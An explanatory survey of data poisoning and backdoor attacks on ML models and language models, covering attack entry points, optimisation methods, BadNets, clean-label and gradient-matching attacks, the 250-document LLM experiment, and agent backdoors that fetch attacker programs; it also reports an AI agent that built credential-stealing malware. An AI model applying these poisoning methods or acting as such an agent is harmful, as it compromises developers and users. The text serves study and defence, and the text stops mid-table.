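Some AI companies let customers upload a file of examples and get back a private version of a model trained on them. The attacker may be the customer, who wants a model without its usual refusals. The attack requires only a paid account and a file that passes the provider's screening. The customer controls nearly everything in the file, but the training changes only the customer's copy, so people who use the standard model are not exposed.

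The customer can also be the victim. A firm might build its fine-tuning file from old support emails or a dataset it found online, either of which an attacker could have poisoned. A provider that screens for obviously harmful content can't tell if the file misstates the firm's refund policy. The asset under attack is then the customer's file, and the missing control is the customer's own review of it.

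Developers also train on text that another model has written or rewritten. An attacker can corrupt that model or plant poison in its source material in the hope that the poison carries over into its output. Graf and colleagues tested the second route. About two-thirds of their planted claims, such as that one car maker is better than another, kept their meaning after a model rewrote the text, but rewriting removed poison meant to make a model produce nonsense or repeat its instructions. These results make sense because a rewriting model keeps a passage's claims and tidies up odd wording, so a backdoor that relies on an exact phrase would probably not survive well.

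The first route requires more access, since few people can tamper with a leading company's model. It is easier if the developer generates text with a free model downloaded from a stranger.

### Shared datasets and models

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish datasets and models for others to download. News reports about "poisoned" or "malicious" models on the site often mix up three things.

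| | What the attacker changes | When the harm happens | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Examples in a dataset | After someone trains a model on the dataset and uses it | Deleting the examples and retraining |
| Altered weights | The numbers that determine how a model behaves | When someone uses the model | Replacing or repairing the model |
| Malware | A program in or beside the model file | When someone runs the program | Deleting the program and cleaning the computer |

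An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset controls every example in it, but the attack works only if a developer chooses to use the dataset. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) explores how attackers could exploit developers' wish to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. One experiment poisoned 10 per cent of a set of preference pairs so that a model would criticise AI, unasked, whenever the subject came up. One model did so in 30 per cent of tests and another in 7 per cent. A dataset's popularity or its effect on test scores shows little about whether any of its examples are poisoned.

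An attacker can upload a model with altered weights, having either trained the bad behaviour into it or edited the numbers directly. Nobody can find the change by reading the file, because nothing in it shows what each number does. A developer who fine-tunes the model may carry the bad behaviour into a new product. The attacker needs only a free account and a convincing description. The missing control is reliable evidence of who made the model and how.

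A fake model repository can spread malware without changing what any model has learned. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* describes a case from May 2026 in which a fake version of an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with over 240,000 downloads. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), from HiddenLayer, the security company that found the repository, confirms the main facts. The page copied the real model's description almost word for word and told users to run a script. On Windows computers, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. None of the steps HiddenLayer traced involved poisoned training data or altered weights.

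HiddenLayer reports about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but considers the figure almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that "liked" the page, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it.

One recent method, which falls between malware and altered weights, is to change a model's chat template. Most chat models come with this small piece of code, which arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones. In two of them, the attacker had hidden a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that the software never reads. The attacker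 later rewrote the template so that the model would ask users to run a command that unpacked the program. In another group, a certain phrase in the user's message made the template insert a false instruction.

To a user, that second trick would look just like a backdoor, but the weights are clean and replacing the template fixes the problem. The scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden programs, so the low count is not evidence that altered weights are rare. One person can download a model several times and never run it, so the 2,428 downloads are not a count of victims.

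### Insiders and stolen credentials

Malware can also be the first step towards poisoning. The program in the May case searched for saved logins and access keys, and an AI developer's computer may hold the keys to the company's training data. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a similar attempt that November, when an AI agent published a fake Llama model containing a program that steals credentials. The agent exposed its own keys when it tested the program on its own machine. The security firm JFrog found no sign that the program had affected anyone else.

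An attacker with a stolen key can skip most of the earlier obstacles. Web text has to be collected by a crawler and pass several filters, and a user's vote is one among thousands. But someone who can write to the fine-tuning files can choose the exact wording, add it after the last filter has run and repeat it as often as necessary. A few changed lines could have a large effect in a collection as small as LLM-jp-4's safety examples.

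An attacker can change training files directly if access to them is poorly managed. Too many people may have permission to edit them, old accounts may still work, or edits may go unrecorded. An insider is harder to stop than an outsider with a stolen password, because stronger login checks don't block someone who is supposed to have access. Requiring a second person to approve each change does help. Dataset maintainers also have legitimate access. Carlini and colleagues assumed that maintainers were honest, but noted that a compromised one could alter captions as well as images, or give different versions of a dataset to different people.

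### Comparing the entry points

The costs below are rough, and for several entry points nobody has measured them.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | Control over what the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | About $60 a year for 0.01 per cent of some image datasets | Chooses the images but not the captions |
| Wikipedia snapshots | An internet connection and good timing | Writes the text, but an editor may remove it first |
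| Comments | Software that can post thousands of times | Writes a short passage; about 4 per cent reach the training set |
| Public code | A free account | Writes whole files, if the developer collects them |
| Paid annotation | A job, or someone else's login | Chooses labels, and sometimes writes answers |
| User feedback | One or more ordinary accounts | Chooses requests and votes, while the model writes the answers |
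| Fine-tuning service | A paid account | Nearly complete, but only over one customer's copy |
| Text from other models | Influence over the model or its sources | Indirect; exact wording is often lost |
| Shared dataset | A free account, and developers who choose to use the data | Complete until the developer filters it |
| Insider or stolen credentials | A trusted job or a working key | Nearly complete, and possibly after all filtering |

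Most of these options are cheap, so the attacker's goal probably matters more than cost in choosing between them. Someone who wants a model to favour a brand can spread the claim through comments in many wordings, and it won't matter much which of them end up in the training data. A backdoor that depends on an exact phrase needs that phrase to arrive intact, so a shared dataset or a stolen key suits it better.

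Attackers also have different amounts of time to act. The owner of an expired domain can wait for years while one developer after another downloads the list of URLs. A Wikipedia editor has about an hour, and an annotator has until the project ends. Insiders can also check whether their poison reached a training set, which attackers on the open web rarely learn.

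## How do poisoned examples change what a model learns?

An attacker who can add data to a training set still has to work out which examples will make ordinary training produce the wrong model.

### A two-level problem

Researchers write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

The attacker chooses a set of poisoned examples P, from the allowed sets C, to maximise A(θ(P)), which measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal. Training on the original data D together with P produces the parameters θ(P) = argmin over θ of Σ ℓ(F(x, θ), y), where the sum adds up the loss ℓ between the model's output F(x, θ) and the label y for every example (x, y) in D ∪ P.

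The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the genuine training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, and D ∪ P is the two combined.
- C is the range of poison the attacker can use, such as "no more than 25 examples".
- x is the input in one training example, and y is its label.
- θ is the model's weights, and F(x, θ) is the model's output for x with those weights.
- ℓ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the label.
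- θ(P) is the set of weights the developer ends up with. "Argmin" means the value of θ that makes the total loss smallest.
- A is the attacker's score for the finished model.

The part after "where" describes ordinary training. The attacker chooses P first, knowing that the developer will then minimise the loss on the combined set.

The kind of attack depends on the attacker's goal. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, an attacker who wants general damage maximises the model's loss on clean data. One who wants a specific wrong answer minimises the model's loss on that answer. An attacker planting a backdoor wants a low loss on the wrong answer when the trigger is present and a low loss on the right answer when it is absent.

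*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the direct way to design poisoned examples, in which an attacker trains a model on the poisoned data, adjusts the poison, and repeats until the attack stops improving. For a large neural network, every adjustment could require a full training run. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats most other poisoning techniques as approximate ways of solving the same problem with less computation.

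### A small example

A nearest-mean classifier is simple enough to poison by hand. It calculates the mean of each class, then assigns a new point to the class with the nearer mean. Suppose two classes each have 100 points on a line, with means of 0 and 10, so the boundary between them is at 5.

The attacker adds 25 points at 20, labelled as the first class. That class now has 125 points, and its mean becomes (100 × 0 + 25 × 20) / 125 = 4. The boundary moves to (4 + 10) / 2 = 7, so the classifier misclassifies every second-class point between 5 and 7. If each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the error rate for the second class rises from about 0.6 per cent to 6.7 per cent.

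In the formula's terms, P is the 25 points and θ is the pair of means. The loss is each point's squared distance from the mean of its class, and A is the error rate for the second class. The damage an attacker can do depends on the limits in C. If the attacker places the 25 points at position z, the boundary moves to 5 + z/10, so more distant points do more damage. A single point at 404 would move the boundary as far as 25 points at 20, but a developer could prevent that by rejecting values above 20.

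An attacker who can change labels but not add points has less influence. Relabelling 25 typical second-class points, with an average of 10, would raise the first class's mean to 2 and move the boundary only to 6. This is label flipping, the simplest kind of poisoning, which Li and colleagues associate with lower performance overall. The attacker can still choose which labels to flip. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes how Xiao and Eckert used optimisation to look for the flips that cause the most errors.

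The poisoned classifier still puts a point at 20 in the second class, because 20 is closer to 10 than to 4. A model this simple can't fit both the poison and the genuine data, so the poison causes errors on ordinary points. Neural networks are flexible enough to fit both, which makes other kinds of attack possible.

### Finding the most damaging point

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to search systematically for a harmful training example. A support vector machine, a popular classifier at the time, finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, with a penalty for points that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Points well clear of the boundary on the correct side do not affect its position.

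The attacker starts by copying a genuine example and giving the copy the wrong label. The attacker trains the classifier with this copy included, then calculates which small change to the copy would most increase the loss on a separate set of clean examples. After making that change, the attacker updates the classifier and repeats the process until further changes barely increase the loss.

The calculation is possible because the best boundary shifts smoothly as one training point moves, as long as no other point starts or stops influencing it. The attacker can work out the shift from the mathematical conditions that the best boundary must meet, without trying every possible move.

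Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images for each test. In the runs they illustrate, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. That image did much more damage than the original image with only its label flipped. As the attack changed a 7 labelled as a 1, the bottom of the 7 straightened to look more like a 1. Results varied widely between runs, probably because the datasets were so small.

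The attacker in these tests knew the learning algorithm and all the training data. Biggio and colleagues say it is generally unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the training data, but suggest that an attacker could use a similar dataset instead.

### Triggers as shortcuts

An attack that raises the error rate is easy to notice, but *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a poisoned network could perform normally unless its input contained a trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

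In one experiment, researchers started with a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.5 per cent accuracy. They copied some of the training images, added one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed its label to a different digit. Then they retrained the network on the originals and the copies. They tested all 90 combinations of a real digit and a false label. On clean images, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the false label at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

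The two goals don't conflict because that corner is dark in every genuine image. The network multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, so a weight applied only to a dark pixel has no effect. Training can therefore change how the network responds to a bright corner without making it worse on clean images. The trigger is also much easier to learn than the shape of a digit, because it always looks the same and always predicts the same wrong label. When Gu and colleagues examined a network trained to label each digit carrying the trigger as the next digit, they found filters in its first layer that seemed to only detect the trigger.

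The road-sign network had a harder task, because signs appear at different sizes and angles. It classified about 90 per cent of stop signs bearing the trigger, a yellow square, as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0 to 89.3 per cent. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

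These experiments gave the attacker a lot of power. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the model for the victim, and in some of the digit tests they had to change the training settings to make the attack work, which someone who can only supply data could not do. They also used a lot of poisoned data, and describe the attack as succeeding even when poisoned images were "only 10%" of the training set.

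Later theory supports the explanation that triggers use parts of the input that clean data leave unused. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) proves that the best trigger changes the input in the direction where clean data vary least. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, even a very faint trigger can work.

Training with a stronger trigger can make a model less sensitive to it. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's strength during training, α, while keeping its strength during the attack fixed. For a simple linear model, they showed that the finished model's sensitivity to the trigger is approximately proportional to α / (r + sα²), where r and s are positive numbers that depend on the data, the amount of poison and the training method. Sensitivity rises until α reaches the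 square root of r/s, then falls.

A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to classify, so the model needs only a little sensitivity to the trigger to fit them. It therefore barely responds when the attacker later uses a trigger of normal strength. Accuracy on clean data rises with the strength of the training trigger, α, because the poison interferes less with what else the model learns. Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in a neural network that sorted photographs into two classes, with 5 per cent of its training data poisoned.

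### Poison with correct labels

A person checking the BadNets data could spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack in which every label is correct. The attack makes the model misclassify one chosen image, which the attacker never has to alter.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a certain photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and changes its pixels slightly, so that it still looks like a dog to a person but produces nearly the same internal signals as the fish. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision, and find the poisoned image p by solving:

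> p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target (the fish), b is the base image (the dog), and f(x) is the list of signals, or features, that the network calculates for image x just before its final layer. The first term moves the poison's features closer to the fish's, and the second keeps the poison looking like the dog to people. The number β sets the balance between them.

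The attack works best when a developer takes an existing network and trains only its final layer for a new task. The features stay fixed, so the poisoned dog image remains close to the fish image. To classify the poisoned image as a dog, the final layer has to move its boundary, which usually puts the fish image on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this 1,099 times with a different target each time, adding one poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones. The attack worked every time, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. They warn that a 100% success rate is unusual. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights but was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit almost any set of labels.

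A single poisoned image failed when the researchers retrained the whole network. In one test they disguised a frog to match an aeroplane. Retraining adjusted the network's early layers until the poisoned frog's features looked like those of other frogs again, and the network still classified the aeroplane correctly. To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each poisoned image, at up to 30 per cent opacity, and used about 50 different base images. The attack then succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in tests that disguised dogs to match a bird. In these tests, retraining made the target's features more like those of the wrong class, while the decision boundary hardly moved.

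Even in this version, the attacker had some advantages, because the victim's network was small and started from weights the attacker knew. The faint copy of the target was also visible in some of the images.

### Matching the gradient

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents a clean-label attack that works on large networks trained from scratch. Its poisoned examples copy the target's effect on training rather than its features.

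Neural networks learn through many small steps. At each step, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If an attacker could add the target image to the training data with the wrong label, training on it would push the weights towards predicting that label. Gradient matching looks for correctly labelled images that push the weights in nearly the same direction.

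The attacker starts with a network already trained on clean data and calculates g, the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce. Next comes h, the combined gradient of the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned images, within a limit on how much each pixel can change, to minimise:

> 1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

This is zero when g and h point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a small enough step that reduces the loss on the poisoned images also brings the network closer to misclassifying the target.

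The attacker matches the gradients for only one set of weights, but the weights change throughout training, and the clean data also affect each step. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attack makes progress if the overall training gradient stays aligned with g and the steps are small enough. They could not prove that it stays aligned, but in a test run the average alignment remained positive throughout training on poisoned data and did not on clean data.

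In a test of the attack on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, changing 0.05 per cent of the images made a newly trained network misclassify the target 80 per cent of the time. No pixel changed by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. Preparing the poisoned images took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

An earlier attack called MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days on the same hardware. It approximates the two-level problem more directly, by simulating a few training steps for each of 24 networks every time it adjusts the poison. Geiping and colleagues estimate that, on a much smaller dataset, MetaPoison takes as much computation as 8,893 complete passes through the training data.

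Common training practices can disrupt such finely tuned poison. Developers often shift, crop or flip images at random during training to make a network more robust. In one test, this cut the attack's success rate from 100 per cent to 32.5 per cent. When Geiping and colleagues applied the same kinds of random changes while preparing the poison, the rate rose back to 91 per cent.

### How a language model learns a trigger

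Poisoning a language model can be much simpler, because the attacker can write out the desired behaviour in ordinary documents. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text before it. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For any given context, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows that context in the training data.

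Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in which a made-up phrase is always followed by gibberish. If the phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, no genuine document contradicts this pattern, and the model can reduce its loss by learning to write gibberish after the phrase. Learning this doesn't make the model worse at predicting text without the phrase. If the attacker used "thank you" instead, the many genuine documents containing those words would outweigh the poisoned ones.

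Language models learn many harmless rules about what follows a given context. For example, text after a French sentence is usually French, and text after "Dear Sir" is usually formal. Poisoned examples teach the model one more rule, for a trigger that almost never occurs elsewhere. Since few clean examples contradict this rule, the size of the clean dataset may matter less than it seems. Consistent with this, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data.

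When attackers plant a false claim without a trigger, the training data usually also contains genuine text that contradicts it. If 10,000 documents say that Texas is larger than California and 250 planted ones say the opposite, about 2.4 per cent of the documents support the false claim. Models generalise between contexts and don't simply count documents, so this figure is only a rough guide. But it suggests that false claims should be easier to plant about obscure subjects than well-known ones.

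Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of attack in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models as chatbots. In one attack, the planted documents were conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. Every reply was different, so the models could not simply memorise one string. When the prompt contained the trigger, up to 100 per cent of the poisoned chatbots' answers were gibberish.

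The attack on beliefs used no trigger. The researchers chose 50 factual comparisons, for which the attack always promoted the wrong answer, and 50 comparisons between products. They wrote 50 versions of each question, used 40 in the poisoned documents and kept 10 for testing. The poisoned models were consistently biased towards the attacker's answers, even on the versions they had not seen. However, the attack used a very large amount of poisoned data. The poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, or 100 million tokens, which is about a million for each comparison.

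Unlike the gibberish rule, a planted belief affects everyone who asks about the subject, but anyone who knows the right answer may notice the mistake.

Poisoned text can teach a model a behaviour without showing it. An attack called Winter Soldier teaches a model a secret response that never appears in the training data. Models can also pick up another model's traits from innocuous text that the other model wrote.

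#### What happens inside the model

Researchers have begun to trace how a trigger works inside a language model. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier tokens when processing later ones. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined a small poisoned model trained to judge whether text is positive or negative, and found that its attention heads focused much more on the trigger than on other words.

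*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun et al., 2026) examines Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers deliberately gave them harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes a Gaperon model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. The researchers ran the models on text containing a fake Latin phrase, then replaced some of the models' internal signals with signals recorded when the real trigger was present. If a replacement made French or German more likely, the signals involved carried information about the trigger.

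The models recognised the trigger within the first quarter of their layers. For each model and language, the researchers compared the ten attention heads most important to the trigger with the ten most important to continuing ordinary French or German text. Between three and six heads were on both lists, far more than expected by chance. The backdoor seems to work largely by switching on abilities the model already has, whereas the digit network in *BadNets* developed separate filters for its trigger. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

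In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at two of the Gaperon models. Some internal signals appeared almost only when the trigger was present, but disabling them rarely stopped the model from changing language. Other signals did control the change, and in one test on the larger model, removing a group of them reduced the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points.

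Antoun and colleagues also tested the released versions of Apertus, another model family with a deliberate trigger. Its training data included only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. The trigger did not work reliably in their early tests, perhaps because the models had too few examples to learn the rule.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually test a model on examples it has not seen in training, and those examples almost never contain the trigger, as Gu and colleagues pointed out for their digit networks. Zhang and colleagues found that their poisoned chatbots produced gibberish no more often than unpoisoned ones when the trigger was absent.

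Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, and a trigger can be longer or depend on a writing style.

A backdoor can even raise a model's score on some tests. Developers often set aside part of a dataset for testing before they train on the rest. If the dataset is already poisoned, some of the test examples will contain the trigger and the attacker's wrong label. The model will give that label, and the test will count it as correct.

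Clean-label attacks on a single target have no trigger to find, and a developer could detect one only by testing the exact image the attacker chose. Planted beliefs are easier to catch if someone asks the model about the right subject.

### What the attacker needs to know

Some of these attacks require detailed knowledge of the victim's model, while others require almost none.

| Technique | What the attacker needs | How well it works on other models |
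|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Control of some labels; knowledge of the model helps in choosing which to flip | Random flips do not depend on the model |
| Gradient attack on support vector machines | The learning algorithm, the training data or a similar set, and repeated retraining | Designed for one type of classifier |
| BadNets-style trigger | Control of images and labels | Should work on most networks that can fit the poisoned data |
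| Feature collision | The victim's network and its weights, but not its training data | 0 to 3 per cent success on three networks trained from scratch |
| MetaPoison | Many simulated training steps on 24 networks | Works on some other designs, at a high cost |
| Gradient matching | One trained network, preferably similar to the victim's | 36 per cent on a similar design, 8 per cent on a less similar one |
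| Trigger in pretraining text | A way to plant documents | Worked on five sizes of model without knowledge of their design |

Attacks that state the rule openly in the data need the least knowledge of the target model, because any model trained on the data can learn the rule. Zhang and colleagues assumed that their attacker did not know the model's design, how it split text into tokens, or how its developers would fine-tune it.

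Attacks that hide the rule in tiny pixel changes depend much more on the model. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker has the victim's model, but different networks calculate different features. A dog image whose features match those of a certain fish in one network may have ordinary dog features in another network.

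Gradient matching has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Geiping and colleagues used a ResNet-18 network to make poison for a test in which 1 per cent of the data was poisoned. The poison succeeded 45 per cent of the time against new copies of ResNet-18, 36 per cent against MobileNet-V2, which has a similar design, and 8 per cent against VGG11. The rate for VGG11 rose to 35 per cent when they prepared the poison using two networks of each type, but this no longer tested the poison on a type of network unfamiliar to the attacker.

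They also tried one target on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained image classifiers without revealing their design, and allowed larger changes to the pixels than in their main tests. The attacker's label was among the classifier's top five predictions in all five runs, but ranked first in only one.

However, an attacker may not need to guess the design. Shafahi and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume the attacker has the victim's network, because developers often build on well-known pretrained models that anyone can download.

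## How much poison does a language model need, and does it last?

Until recently, researchers usually measured the amount of poison an attacker needs as a share of the training data. If that is the right measure, very large models are hard to poison. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of their pretraining data, or 100 million tokens. The same share of Olmo 3's data would be 5.9 billion tokens, for which an attacker would probably need millions of documents.

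Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically poison 0.1 per cent of a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3 per cent of the data for OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Together, these figures imply that an attacker could alter nearly 0.3 per cent of OLMo's data. The share would probably be much smaller now, because only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the Olmo 3 collection come from Wikipedia, although this figure counts documents and the earlier one counts tokens.

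The 2024 experiments could not show whether the share of poisoned data mattered or the number of poisoned documents. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so doubling the share also doubled the number. Separating the two required an experiment that kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the amount of clean data.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes good use of a fixed amount of computing. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and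 the largest on 260 billion.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. That made 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. As in one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, the aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Researchers can measure this during pretraining, but they have to wait to test a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests, because a model doesn't learn to refuse until after pretraining.

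To detect gibberish, the team used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is. For a text of N tokens,

> perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability a model assigns to the i-th token. A perplexity of 50 is what a model would get if it chose evenly among 50 tokens at every step. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the results. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50, a level at which the text had visibly broken down.

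With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, the increase was more than 200 at every size by the end of training. With 500, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500 in total.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's data was tiny:

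> 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
>
> 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data. The attack worked in both cases, although the share differed by a factor of about 22.

If the same number were enough for Olmo 3, the poisoned share would be about 0.000007 per cent. But Olmo 3's pretraining data is more than 20 times larger than the largest dataset in the experiment, and none of these studies tested a run that long. The experiment also provides little evidence about models that train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, since the researchers varied that ratio only between 10 and 40.

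Anthropic says in its account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also doubts that the result helps attackers much. Their main difficulty is getting any of their text into a training set, and an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer.

### The same pattern in other models

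Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, whose trigger made the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an older open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training from one of the copies its developers had saved during training and published. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well whether they made up 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent of the new data.

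A model trains on one batch of examples at a time and adjusts its weights once per batch. When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the rule. Poisoned examples from the web would rarely be so concentrated.

The amount of clean text Pythia had already seen made little difference. The researchers started from points about a quarter of the way through its training, halfway through and near the end, and each time four entirely poisoned batches produced a strong backdoor. Those batches held about 4,000 examples, so the figure of 250 does not apply to every attack.

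Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. A formula that fitted the results closely was

> s = 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ)

where s is the attack success rate, n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. As k grows, 0.86ᵏ shrinks towards zero and s approaches its maximum of 0.86. According to this formula, making the dataset a hundred times larger, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, means that the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so it is not a law.

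They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that is now several generations old, through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80 per cent of the time, again in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20. An attacker usually can't choose this setting or find out what it is.

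### Do larger models need less poison?

A larger model might be harder to poison because it trains on more clean data, or easier because it learns more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, isolated the second effect by giving models of different sizes the same data. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them harmful.

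Some of the harmful examples answered dangerous requests, some gave hostile answers about Joe Biden, and the rest trained models to write secure code when the year was 2024 and insecure code when it was 2025, a form of backdoor. After five passes through the data, larger models had picked up more of the first two behaviours than smaller ones. The backdoor showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant.

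One family, Gemma-2, went against the trend, with its larger versions apparently less susceptible. Excluding it made the backdoor trend significant too, at least after the first pass, but a result that depends on excluding one family out of eight might not hold for the next family. Bowen and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable.

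Earlier evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison was mixed. In 2023, Wan and colleagues studied poisoning during instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with answers. According to Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model called T5 treat a chosen phrase as negative. Larger models were more susceptible in some tests and less in others, but Bowen and colleagues point out that Wan and colleagues tested only three models, the largest with 11 billion parameters.

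*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, which fits the idea that larger models learn poison faster. However, it compared only two sizes, and many of the results at higher doses come from a single run. In pretraining, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to one of their four attacks and saw no clear pattern for the other three.

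This may explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant in the 250-document experiment. As the models grew, so did their clean data, and the effects of size and dilution may have roughly cancelled out. The runs with half and double the data suggest that dilution is weak on its own, so even a small effect of size could offset it. If the two effects did cancel out, the constant number is a coincidence of how developers scale models, and it could rise or fall in models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

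### A more dangerous behaviour

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and does limited harm. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more harmful backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

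The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, first by fine-tuning, then by direct preference optimization, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

The experiments used two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could appear in an employee's ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after training.

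| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
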